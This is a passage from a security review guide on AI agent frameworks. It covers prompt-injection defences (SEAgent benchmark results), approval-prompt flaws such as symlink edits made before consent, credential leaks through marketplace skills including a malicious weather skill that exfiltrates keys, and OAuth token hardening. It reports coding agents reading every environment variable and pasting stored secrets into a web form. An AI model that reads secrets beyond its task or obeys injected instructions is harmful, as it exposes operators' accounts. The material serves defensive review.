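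SEAgent clears the graph and each agent's context after every request, so an old web search doesn't block an unrelated task. A memory module stores earlier requests and tool results along with their origins. If a later request needs one of them, SEAgent restores the matching arrows to the graph. An instruction planted in an earlier email would therefore still be labelled as a tool result when it is retrieved.

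### What SEAgent's evaluation measured

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. InjecAgent has 80 tools and attacks meant to trigger harmful actions or steal data, and the researchers added attacks through retrieved documents. AgentDojo has 74 tools for simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work. The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, a defence that separates tools from each other.

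| Attacks | Success with no defence | Success against IsolateGPT | Success against SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, harmful actions | 7.2% to 21.8% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.3% to 46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents | 49.7% to 80.0% | 3.3% to 54.6% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The model ignored some of the injected instructions on its own. SEAgent's rules were triggered about as often as the attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent, which suggests that the rules stopped the attacks and that the zeros were not due to an unusually cautious model. The evidence on confused deputies is much more limited. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them, so they relied on the smart-lock case.

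The researchers used API-Bank, a set of 214 ordinary tasks with 52 tools, to measure how this protection affects accuracy. They ran the tasks first with each conversation condensed into a single request and SEAgent's memory off, then with the original conversations and the memory on. The scores are the percentage of tool calls and arguments that were correct.

| Tools needed | Condensed: no defence | Condensed: SEAgent | Original: no defence | Original: SEAgent |
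|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.3% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 77.8% |
| Two | 79.3% | 71.3% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

With memory on, average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference. But accuracy fell by 24 percentage points on tasks that use two tools, such as reading a calendar and then sending a message. An operator would want to know the cause of this drop before relying on the memory module.

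SEAgent blocked only two harmless tasks in the condensed version. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled unfiltered, before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would remove the false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also let the agent take such actions after reading text planted by an attacker, which the rule had prevented.

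The researchers also ran travel and mortgage tasks with several agents. SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks than the undefended system, while using 32% and 39% fewer tokens respectively. These gains come from how it handles memory. The benchmark's tools were simulated and had no real data, so the researchers left out the labels and the security rules. The results don't show how often the rules would obstruct a team of agents.

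### The assumptions behind the zero

The 0% success rate depends on correct labels, trustworthy tools and attacks of the kinds the rules were written for. Ji and colleagues derived five attack routes from their model of an agent system. They wrote rules for four and relied on separate contexts for the fifth, in which a malicious user instructs the agent directly. In their tests, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels for API-Bank and people corrected them. SEAgent doesn't warn an operator who labels a tool wrongly, and it allows any call that no rule matches.

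The assumption about tools excludes much of what a reviewer has to examine. If a skill's script steals files, or a connector changes after approval, the tool's label is no longer accurate. SEAgent would still apply it, because the labels are fixed in advance.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that policy enforcement alone cannot solve the problem, because the policy code cannot tell a manipulated call from a genuine one. SEAgent partly addresses this by checking the route that information took, but it can't distinguish two requests that take the same route. If the operator asks the assistant to email the person named in an invitation, the information passes from calendar to assistant to mail, just as it does in the attack, so the rule blocks both. The low rate of false alarms on API-Bank suggests that its tasks seldom combined outside text with sensitive actions, whereas an assistant with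 access to a mailbox combines them constantly.

Some attacks need no sensitive action. An email could lead the assistant to give the operator a false summary, and no rule would match because the only output is text. SkillGuard had a similar limit with attacks that changed only a document's wording.

These rules are still worth having. They work best for combinations that the operator knows in advance are never needed, such as text from a stranger leading to a shell command. For combinations that are sometimes legitimate, SEAgent can ask the user, and the protection then depends on how well the question is worded and how carefully the user reads it.

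### What an approval must bind

An approval should cover one exact action, including its arguments and destination, for a stated period. If the framework records only that the user approved "an email" or "a command", somebody can change the details between the approval and the action.

In OpenClaw, the approval for a command on a connected machine covers the program's location, every argument, the working directory and the environment. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record the script's contents, and it blocks the command if the file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one file to record, it doesn't create the approval.

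According to GitHub's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* (2026), a caller with an approval's identifier could reuse the approval with different environment values in earlier versions of OpenClaw. Those values can change what a program does even if the visible command is unchanged. Version 2026.2.26 requires the command, directory, session and a hash of the environment to match those in the approval. GitHub rates the flaw as low severity because it affected only operators who used approvals on connected machines.

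The text that the user reads before approving an action must describe the action that will run. In many coding agents, the model writes that text. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that a compromised agent can then describe a harmless action while a different one runs. The framework should instead use ordinary code to generate the text from the call it is about to execute.

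Even when ordinary code produces the approval prompt, the prompt can show the wrong target. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports tests of six coding assistants in projects that contained a symbolic link, a file name that leads to another file. Several asked for permission to edit a file in the project, then changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In some cases the real target appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the prompt. Augment didn't ask for permission. Windsurf and Amazon Q asked, but wrote to the file before the user had answered, so their buttons could only undo the change.

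The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability:

| Vendor | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Cursor and Google | Fixed it |
| Augment and Windsurf | Acknowledged the report, with no fix announced |
| Anthropic | Rejected the report as outside its threat model |

Anthropic argued that the user had trusted the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. Wiz replied that a person can't give informed consent to a change in one file when the prompt names another. Wiz has the better argument. Trusting a project is a reasonable basis for letting an agent edit it, but doesn't show what the user wants done with files outside it. Claude Code now warns about such links. Anthropic says the warning shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, so the reviewer should test the installed version. The fix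 is to work out the file's real location first, show it in the prompt and write nothing until the user agrees.

A person also has to answer the approval requests. GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) describes OpenClaw clients that could automatically approve requests for risky tools without enough involvement from the user.

The reviewer can test all of this with a harmless command that writes a marker file. After approving it, the reviewer changes one argument, the directory, an environment value or the script's contents, and tries to reuse the approval. The framework should either refuse or run exactly what the user approved. If the mail tool also asks for approval, the reviewer should repeat the test there, because OpenClaw's command approvals do not cover that tool.

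### How standing approvals widen

When a user clicks "always allow", their decision becomes a rule that may cover far more than the action on the screen. OpenClaw offers several kinds of "always allow" rule, and their limits differ considerably.

| Standing approval in OpenClaw | What stays fixed | What can change without a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow here" for a command | The program, exact arguments and directory | When and how often it runs |
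| "Always allow" for a scheduled job | The agent, the job's definition, the command, directory and environment | When the unchanged job runs |
| "Allow always" for a tool on an MCP server | The agent, server and tool | All the arguments |
| A manual entry that names only a program | The program | All the arguments |
| Automatic approval for skills' programs | The list of programs that known skills refer to | The list itself, when skills change |

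Suppose the assistant sends email through an MCP server and the operator chooses "Allow always" for a message to the sister. The operator was deciding about one recipient, but OpenClaw records an approval for the sending tool with any arguments, so the next message can go to a stranger. For programs that skills use, the approval can widen when the operator installs another skill, even if nobody changes the approval settings.

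Before version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's command approvals were also wider because they did not depend on the directory. OpenClaw now ignores those older entries. Approvals for scheduled jobs last until someone revokes them or changes the job's definition, or until they reach a limit in days if the operator has set one. Changing the definition back does not restore the approval.

If the operator withdraws an approval for an MCP tool, the current session may keep using the stored decision. The reviewer should list every standing approval, compare its real scope with the table of parties and resources, and revoke one during a session to see when the prompts return. SEAgent needs the same check because its "always allow this pattern" option permanently approves a path that a later attack could also use.

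Rules that approve or block shell commands by matching their text have failed repeatedly, so a reviewer shouldn't count them as a security boundary.

### The cost of asking

Permission prompts protect users only if they read them. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* relays a warning that people may get used to granting permission without looking at the details. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In a separate analysis that year, it found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40%.

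Neither figure proves that people approve by habit, because most requests from a coding agent are probably fine and a careful user would approve most of them too. Anthropic's experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, which suggests that some of them had moved from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. An organisation can measure this better by inserting harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones its staff receive and counting how many people refuse them.

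A simple calculation helps to decide when to ask. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, r the chance that the user notices when asked, L the loss if the action goes ahead, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > c

Suppose each approval prompt takes 15 seconds and the user catches half of the wrong actions. If forwarding private mail to a stranger would cause ten hours of trouble, prompting before each forward is worthwhile when more than one in 1,200 is wrong. A mistaken forecast might waste a minute, so prompting before each forecast lookup is worthwhile only if more than half the lookups are wrong.

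The value of r depends on all the other prompts. If constant requests reduce it from 0.5 to 0.05, the same prompt about the mail prevents a tenth as much harm. Adding a prompt for the forecast can therefore make the mail less safe. The reviewer should remove prompts for actions that can do little damage and use fixed rules to block actions that the operator never needs. The remaining prompts should be for actions that are sometimes legitimate and hard to reverse, such as sending a document to a new recipient.

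By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without any prompt, which is too permissive for an assistant that reads strangers' email. If the operator turns prompts on, OpenClaw refuses a command by default when nobody can be reached to answer, so an overnight job may fail. An operator tired of failed jobs may change that setting to allow the command instead, so the reviewer should check it.

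## Checking where OAuth tokens and keys are stored and how they leak

An approval prompt protects the mailbox only while requests go through the framework. Anyone who copies the assistant's mail token can usually call the mail provider from another computer, where none of the framework's checks run. The reviewer therefore has to find every copy of the token and work out who can read it.

### From consent to disk

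After the operator consents, the framework's process receives the access token and any refresh token and holds them in memory. The access token could stay there, because it expires soon. The framework writes the refresh token to disk so that the operator doesn't have to sign in again after every restart.

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* tells operators to assume that anything in the framework's state directory, `~/.openclaw`, may contain secrets.

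| Credential | Where OpenClaw keeps it |
|---|---|
| OAuth access and refresh tokens for MCP servers | A shared database, `state/openclaw.sqlite` |
| Logins for model providers | A separate database for each agent |
| WhatsApp credentials | A JSON file in the `credentials` folder |
| Telegram, Discord and Slack bot tokens | Usually the configuration file or environment variables |

OpenClaw recommends permissions of 600 for files and 700 for folders, which on Linux and macOS block every account except the owner's and the administrator's. It also recommends full-disk encryption on the gateway's machine, but describes no separate encryption for the databases.

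The databases are a recent change. In early 2026, OpenClaw kept every API key in one plaintext file that every skill could read, according to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*. The ClawHavoc skills mainly targeted that file, and keys that users had deleted from it survived in `.bak` backups. A threat model from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also lists OAuth tokens in unencrypted JSON files and recommends the operating system's keychain instead. Moving tokens into SQLite didn't change who can read them, because a SQLite database is an ordinary file that any program can query if it can open it.

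File permissions have sometimes been wrong as well. OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026) describes how OpenClaw, before version 2026.2.17, let other users of the same computer read session transcripts, including any secrets in tool output. GitLab's *@axonflow/openclaw fix introduces plugin cache and credential-file permission hardening* describes the same problem with a plugin's own registration credentials. OpenClaw's `openclaw security audit --fix` command tightens permissions on its state and configuration files, but plugins and skills create files too, so the reviewer should still list the actual permissions of every credential file.

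A skill may run its own Google sign-in and save the tokens in a file outside OpenClaw's state directory, elsewhere in the operator's home folder. OpenClaw's storage list does not include that file, and restricting access to the state directory does not protect it. The reviewer can find it by comparing the home folder before and after the sign-in.

For API keys and other fixed secrets, OpenClaw offers SecretRefs. The configuration contains only a reference, and the gateway fetches the secret at startup from an environment variable, a file or a password manager. SecretRefs are optional, and OpenClaw still accepts plaintext secrets. They also don't cover OAuth refresh tokens, because SecretRefs are read-only and a provider may replace a refresh token when the framework uses it. An operator who has moved every API key to a password manager may therefore still have the refresh token for a mail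 account on disk. For such credentials, OpenClaw advises isolation through the operating system, a container or an external credential proxy.

### The credential-leak study

When an agent runs a skill's script, the framework adds whatever the script prints to the context window. Developers often print a token while testing to see whether the login worked. An ordinary program would show the token in the developer's own terminal, but an agent sends it to the model provider and records it in the session transcript. Anyone who can question or mislead the agent may then be able to extract the token.

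In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills listed on the SkillsMP marketplace by February 12, 2026, and narrowed the sample down in three stages.

1. They searched the instructions and code for credentials, then kept skills whose code passed a credential to a print statement, a file or a network call, or whose instructions handled credentials suspiciously. This left 3,156 skills.
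2. They ran each of these under Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with mock credentials. Each mock credential had a marker unique to that skill, so any copy could be traced. Every skill had three ordinary runs and three in which outside content tried to make the agent reveal a key. The researchers kept 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run.
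3. Three researchers compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills, since a skill has to send a key to the service that issued it. They judged 437 careless and 83 malicious.

The 520 affected skills make up 3.1% of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. At that rate the whole marketplace would have about 5,200 affected skills. Negligence accounted for 1,371 of the issues:

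| Kind of negligence | Issues | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure through logs, debug output or API responses | 1,007 (73.5%) | 352 |
| Credentials written into code, documentation or configuration | 249 (18.2%) | 107 |
| Credentials passed in command-line arguments or web addresses | 110 (8.0%) | 77 |
| Credentials left in temporary files, shell history or caches | 5 (0.4%) | 5 |

The 73.5% is a share of the negligence issues only. Of all 1,708 issues, exposure through output made up 59%.

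One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token after signing in. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that an attacker could extract them by planting text in outside content. The skill's author had not tried to steal anything, and the print statement would have been a minor mistake in a program that only its developer ran.

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as leaking during normal execution, which overstates how often skills leak without an attacker. For 237 of the 520, the leak appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and these skills counted as affected because of the hostile runs. At most 283 skills leaked consistently without an attacker.

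In 68 skills, code sent credentials to a machine an attacker controlled. One of them, weather-data-fetcher, advertised weather forecasts, but its script also read the user's credential file and posted it to the attacker's address. An operator who read only its description would have found nothing wrong. For 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the researchers had to read the instructions and code together to identify the leak.

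Credentials written into a skill usually belong to its developer, but they can still expose the operator's documents. If the skill uploads those documents to the developer's storage account with a published key, anyone else who downloads the skill can open that account. Of the 107 skills with credentials written into them, about 72% showed signs of AI-assisted development in their GitHub history. Chen and colleagues infer that coding assistants spread this practice, but they give no comparable figure for skills without such credentials. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found secrets in 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public code changes. It cautions against blaming the tool for the whole difference, because developers still decide what to publish.

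Removing a published secret or a malicious skill does not remove its copies. SkillsMP's maintainers deleted all 83 malicious skills after the researchers reported them, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with credentials written into the skill. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository, so a developer who finds a published secret has to cancel it with the provider. Malicious code also survived in copies. After ClawHub banned the publisher of one trading skill, a search by name found only four remaining forks. Yet a single malicious payload had reached 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names, so a reviewer should search for copies by content.

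The 3.1% figure is probably too low. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret after it was copied to another variable. Each run lasted at most 120 seconds. Real services also reject fake credentials, so code that runs only after a successful login may never have run. Rates on other marketplaces could be higher or lower.

Chen and colleagues recommend that frameworks remove recognisable credentials from program output before it reaches the model. This filter would catch the Google Workspace tokens, but probably not a password that looks like an ordinary word. A safer design is for each tool to return only named fields. The weather skill could return a temperature and a chance of rain, and the framework would discard anything else the script printed.

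### The coding agent that could not find its configuration file

An agent can also expose secrets without a faulty skill or an attacker. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* on November 22 that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for a human-resources system.

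The assistant needed one setting but had permission to read every value in its environment. A person might also print all the variables to find the missing one, but everything an agent reads is copied into its context window.

A test by Roleke suggests that this behaviour is common. Roleke planted realistic fake secrets in six projects and recorded all traffic between several coding agents and their model providers. When asked to look around a project and help set it up, every agent sent its provider at least one secret from each project on every run. The request strongly encouraged the agents to open configuration files, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks. Sending a secret to a model provider does not make it public, but the operator no longer controls every copy.

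Agents can also leak secrets through their actions. In Okta's *Phishing the agent*, researchers asked an agent to complete an enquiry form on a mock business website, and it pasted its whole store of passwords and keys into the email field. The model was small and had no safety training, so a current commercial model would probably do better. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak with any model.

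The fix is to start the agent with an empty environment and add only the variables the task needs. If the agent needs a setting from a larger file, a tool can return only that value. If the file is missing, the tool should report an error and stop. The reviewer can test this by removing the file on a test machine and checking what the agent reads next.

### Logs, approval files and backups

Leaked secrets can remain in logs and transcripts after a session ends. OpenClaw always removes recognised secrets from both, and operators can add patterns for their own tokens, but a secret that matches no pattern remains. Transcripts can be stored in both the agent's database and the session files that older versions used. Sandbox folders may also contain copies of any file the agent opened there.

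When a user chooses "Don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves the command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. Developers sometimes publish that file with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro, a security company, found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), some were in older versions of the files, in shared settings and in saved agent conversations. Deleting the current settings file would not remove those.

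The framework can tie an approval to a command's exact arguments by storing a hash of the command instead of its text. It can then recognise the same command later without keeping any password in it. Until the framework does this, users should keep secrets out of commands they approve and exclude the local settings file from version control.

Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, keeps credentials in files that its export function excluded. After each failed request to a model provider, it also wrote a debugging file that contained the whole request, including a working token. Foma (2026), a blogger who uses Hermes, reports that exports included the debugging files because they were not on the exclusion list, and found seven of them on one installation.

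Version 0.22 of Hermes stopped its export function from leaking tokens. Foma then planted a fake token in a test copy of a debugging file and ran a forensic tool that reads Hermes's folder directly. The token appeared unmasked in the output because the tool did not use the export function. Hermes now also masks the token before writing the debugging file, so anything that reads the file later gets only the masked version. Files written before this change still need to be deleted.

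Foma also summarises a breach at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An attacker used an exposed access key to copy recordings of coding-agent sessions that Cursor shared with Fireworks, a company that runs AI models. A few recordings still contained credentials, which affected fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers. The attacker used these credentials to reach Cursor's internal systems and place a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in the service that delivers extensions to Cursor users. Up to 5,000 people could have received it in about eleven hours. Cursor responded by scanning its stored data for secrets, although scanning can find them only after they have been saved.

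Some operators write keys into the instruction files that an agent reads at the start of each session. Radware's *The New .env* reports that, in two thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation. A secret scan that covers only the usual setup guides would miss those keys.

### Which attacker each kind of storage stops

An operator can keep a token in a file that other accounts can read, in a file with strict permissions, in the operating system's keyring, or with a broker. A keyring encrypts secrets and releases them to programs after the user logs in. A broker is a separate service that holds the token. The agent sends it a request without a token, and the broker adds the token, calls the mail provider and returns the result.

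| Attacker | Readable file | Strict permissions | Keyring | Separate broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user of the same computer | Gets the token | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Someone with an unencrypted backup or disk | Gets the token | Gets the token | Stopped without the keyring's password | Finds no token, but perhaps the agent's login for the broker |
| A malicious skill script in the operator's account | Gets the token | Gets the token | Often gets it while the keyring is unlocked | Cannot get the token, but may be able to use it through the broker |
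| An outsider whose text misleads an agent with a shell | Gets the token | Gets the token | Often gets it while the keyring is unlocked | Cannot get the token, but may be able to use it through the broker |

Strict file permissions separate accounts, but not programs running under the same account. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes malware that was already running as the user and directed AI agents on the victim's computer to search for files likely to contain secrets. Docker points out that the attack needed no privilege escalation, because the agent could already read the developer's entire home folder.

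A keyring encrypts tokens but gives them limited protection from other code running in the same account. If the assistant has to send a reminder at three in the morning, nobody is there to type a password, so the gateway must be able to get the decrypted token by itself. A skill's script running in that account can usually get the token the same way. Some keyrings restrict an entry to one program, which stops a separate script but not a plugin running inside the gateway's process. An encrypted token file has the same weakness if the gateway can read the key. Full-disk encryption protects a computer only while it is locked or switched off, and Auth0 notes that people often run OpenClaw on machines that are always on.

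A broker keeps the token from the agent only if it runs in a separate account, container or machine. Auth0 sells one such broker, Token Vault, which stores refresh tokens and issues access tokens for one service at a time. Its command-line program lets an agent search mail without seeing a token. But the program keeps its credentials in the local keyring, so a malicious script in the same account could run the same search and might be able to read those credentials. The refresh tokens are better protected because Token Vault stores them elsewhere.

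Even a well-isolated broker can become a confused deputy. If it sends any email the agent requests, an outsider who misleads the agent can send email without the token. The broker has to check each request against its own rules, including which hosts it may send the token to. Using a broker still helps because an attacker can act only through it, and only while it accepts the agent's requests. The operator also has a record of each request.

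### Is plaintext acceptable on a personal computer?

LumaDock's *Keep your API keys safe in OpenClaw*, a guide from a hosting company, describes plaintext keys as "probably fine" for local personal use. This is more defensible than it may seem, because one person owns the computer and the agent must be able to use the tokens unattended. A malicious program in the same account could therefore get the tokens even if they were encrypted, so encryption adds complexity for little gain. Plaintext storage also fits OpenClaw's trust model.

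By that argument, encryption is a weak defence against malicious skills, but it doesn't follow that plaintext is safe. A computer with one human user still runs code and reads text from many other people. The ClawHavoc skills collected keys from personal installations without needing another user account. Plaintext keys also leak more easily through backups and published folders, where encryption would still have protected them.

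Whether plaintext is acceptable depends on what else can read the file and what the token permits. On a dedicated machine with an encrypted disk, a plaintext file with strict permissions is reasonable for a token that can read only calendar free/busy times. Plaintext is not reasonable if the token can read and send all of the operator's mail and the same account also runs third-party skills or gives the agent a shell. In that case, the operator should move the token to a broker or run the skills and shell in a sandbox that cannot access the state directory. Either change protects the token better than encrypting the file and leaving everything in one account.

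### An audit with a marked dummy token

The reviewer can trace these leaks with the method Chen and colleagues used for skills. The test needs a separate installation with no real accounts.

1. **List the stores.** Record every file, database, environment variable and keyring entry that should contain a credential, with its owner and permissions. On OpenClaw, also run `openclaw secrets audit --check`, which reports plaintext secrets in the configuration and other known files.
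2. **Create the tokens.** Give each store and each skill its own random marker, so that a copy reveals its source. Make each token resemble a real one from that provider. Otherwise a filter that would remove a real token may let the dummy through.
3. **Provide a service that accepts them.** A real mail provider would refuse the dummy token, and the test would miss code that runs after login. A small test server can complete the sign-in and issue marked access and refresh tokens.
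4. **Use the agent normally.** Run each skill, let a token expire, restart the gateway, create a backup and export a profile. Repeat each task at least three times, because the model may act differently.
5. **Cause failures.** Make the test server return an error, remove a configuration file, and approve a harmless command that contains a marker. Then give the agent a test page that asks it to display its credentials.
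6. **Search for the markers.** Include the home folder, temporary folders, databases, logs, transcripts, shell history, version history, backups and exports. Record outgoing traffic too, including requests to the model provider, as Roleke did. Search for common encodings of each marker as well as the plain text.
7. **Try to read each store.** Use a second account on the computer, a harmless skill script and a sandboxed session.
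8. **Replace the tokens and search again.** Old values can remain in backup files and in the unused space of a SQLite database.

The marker should appear only in its intended store, in the memory of the process that uses it, and in requests to the service that issued it. With a broker, it should not appear on the agent's side at all.

| Where the marker appears | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
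| A file that the second account can read | Permissions that are too broad | Restrict the file and correct the code that creates it |
| The output of the skill script used in step 7 | The script shares an account with the token store | Isolate the script or move the token to a broker |
| The context window or a request to the model provider | A script printed the token, or the agent read the file or environment | Return only named fields and remove unneeded variables |
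| A log or debugging file | The framework recorded a whole request | Mask the token before writing the file |
| A saved approval | The framework stored the command's text | Store a hash and keep secrets out of commands |
| A backup, export or older version of a file | The copying tool did not exclude that file | Delete the copy where possible and cancel the token |
| Traffic to any other machine | A malicious or faulty skill | Remove the skill and cancel every credential it could read |

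A test that finds no stray markers covers only the tasks and failures the reviewer tried. The reviewer should repeat it after installing a skill or updating the framework, since either can add a new file or print statement.

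## Limiting what a stolen token can do

An audit can miss a copy of a token, and other companies may hold copies that the reviewer cannot search for. The reviewer should therefore assume that a thief already has the assistant's mail token and work out what the thief could do with it.

What a stolen token can do depends on its scope, which service accepts it (its audience), how long it lasts, whether its user must also prove possession of a secret key, and how quickly the operator can revoke it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the Internet Engineering Task Force's advice on all of these. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) is a draft update that addresses threats discovered since then.

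### One hour against six days

A thief who copies only a one-hour access token can use it for at most an hour. With the refresh token, the thief can keep obtaining new access tokens until somebody notices, even if that takes six days. Some providers also require the program's own secret before they accept a refresh token, but an agent on a personal computer often stores that secret near the token.

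The damage is not always 144 times greater. Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 messages and receives two more every hour. The thief's program can copy all the stored mail within an hour, and it sends 20 fraudulent emails an hour.

| Stolen token | Hours of use | Messages whose text the thief can read | Fraudulent emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token, read and send | 1 | 20,002 | 20 |
| Refresh token, read and send | 144 | 20,288 | 2,880 |
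| Refresh token, send only | 144 | 0 | 2,880 |
| Refresh token, read headers only | 144 | 0 | 0 |

The short lifetime prevents nearly all the fraudulent emails, but the thief can still read almost all the stored mail. Limiting the scope to message headers hides the text of every message for all six days, including password-reset links that could give the thief access to accounts whose tokens never leaked. The thief can still see who writes to the operator and about what.

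An assistant that only sorts mail by sender could work with the headers scope. One that has to answer mail could not.

### Detecting and cancelling a stolen token

Refresh token rotation can shorten the 144 hours even if nobody notices the theft. Each time the framework uses its refresh token, the provider issues a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the framework will later present a token that the provider has already cancelled. The provider can't tell which of the two is the thief, so it cancels the current refresh token as well, and the operator has to sign in again.

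In the example, the framework refreshes about once an hour, so the provider would detect the conflict within an hour. The thief's last access token might work for another hour. Rotation would reduce the exposure from 144 hours to about two. It helps much less if the assistant is switched off for a week, because the framework isn't making the refresh requests that would reveal the conflict. It also fails against a malicious script that stays on the computer and copies each new access token.

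Under RFC 9700, refresh tokens held by public clients must be either rotated or bound to a key. Public clients are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own, such as an app on a laptop.

The operator can also revoke a token by telling the authorisation server, the part of the provider that issues tokens, to cancel it. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, recommends that every authorisation server support revocation. But some services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, so they will accept a revoked token until it expires. Revocation also cannot recover mail that the thief has already copied.

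### Tying a token to one service or one key

RFC 8707, a standard from 2020, lets a program name the service where it intends to use a token. The program puts the service's address in a `resource` parameter, and the authorisation server can restrict the token to that service, called its audience. If the weather service received the calendar token and tried to use it at a third service, that service would reject it if it checks the audience. The restriction doesn't stop a thief from using the calendar token at the calendar service. It also fails if the authorisation server ignores the parameter or the receiving service skips the check.

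Proof of possession protects a token even at its intended service. RFC 9449 defines one method, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works as follows:

1. The framework creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key.
2. The authorisation server ties the access token to the public key.
3. For each request, the framework signs a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, and a hash of the token.
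4. The service checks that the signature matches the key to which the token is tied.

A thief who finds a DPoP token in a log cannot produce the signature needed to use it. But a malicious script running in the operator's account may be able to copy the private key along with the token. Hardware that never releases the key prevents copying, although the script may still be able to use it to sign requests. The provider must also support DPoP, so an operator can't add it to a service that accepts only ordinary bearer tokens.

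webdevkb's *Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP / mTLS) and Refresh Token Rotation* advises that tokens kept on a server don't need this protection because the user's device has no token to steal. That is true only of theft from the device. In the Salesloft Drift case, described below, the thieves took tokens from a company's servers.

Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program use one token to request another. Auth0 proposes it for OpenClaw's skills, so that a skill reading the calendar would receive a short-lived token that cannot send email. The benefit depends on the authorisation server's rules, because the standard does not require the new token to be more limited than the original. A thief who takes the original token may be able to exchange it too, and revoking the original does not necessarily cancel tokens already issued in exchange for it.

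### Why MCP forbids passing a token on

Suppose the assistant reads the calendar through a remote MCP server run by another company. In the simplest design, the agent would send the calendar provider's token to the MCP server, which would forward it with each request. This is called token passthrough, and the latest version of the protocol, dated July 28, 2026, forbids it.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to accept only tokens issued for its own use and says it "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens". If the server needs access to a calendar, it must obtain a separate token from the calendar provider. The agent's token then works only on the MCP server.

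Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons against token passthrough. If the server accepts tokens meant for other services, a thief can use a token stolen elsewhere to get data out through the server. The calendar provider may enforce limits that depend on knowing which program is calling, and passthrough hides this. The provider's logs may also attribute requests to the wrong program, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

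A reviewer can test the audience check by sending the MCP server a valid token issued for a different test server. The MCP server should reject it. The reviewer should also record the MCP server's requests to a dummy calendar service and confirm that the agent's token never appears in them.

A separate token doesn't protect the operator if someone breaks into the MCP server, which holds calendar tokens for all its users. The authorisation rules cover only servers reached over HTTP. A local server that communicates with the agent through standard input and output should take its credentials from the environment instead.

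The July version helps protect agents from malicious authorisation servers. An agent may deal with many authorisation servers, and one could try to make it hand over a login code that another issued. When a response names its issuer, the agent must now check that the name matches the server it meant to use. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that this and the version's other authorisation changes apply long-established OAuth practice.

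Some of the protocol's scope rules can widen a token's access over time. If the server's first refusal doesn't name the scopes a request needs, the agent asks for every scope the server lists as supported. When a later task needs more permission, the agent should request the new scopes along with all those it requested before, so that earlier tasks keep working. After a month, the agent may hold a token that covers every task it has done. Under the protocol's guidance, servers should list only a minimal set of scopes, but the agent's operator doesn't control that list. The reviewer should inspect the scopes of a token that has been in use for some time, and the operator should occasionally disconnect the service and start again with the smallest set.

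### How an MCP proxy becomes a confused deputy

An MCP server can obey the ban on passthrough and still give a stranger access to the operator's account. *Security Best Practices* describes how this happens with a proxy, an MCP server that connects many agents to one outside service. Four conditions have to hold:

- The proxy uses a single identity at the outside service for all its agents.
- Any program can register with the proxy and choose the address that will receive its login codes.
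- The outside service remembers the user's consent in a browser cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each newly registered program.

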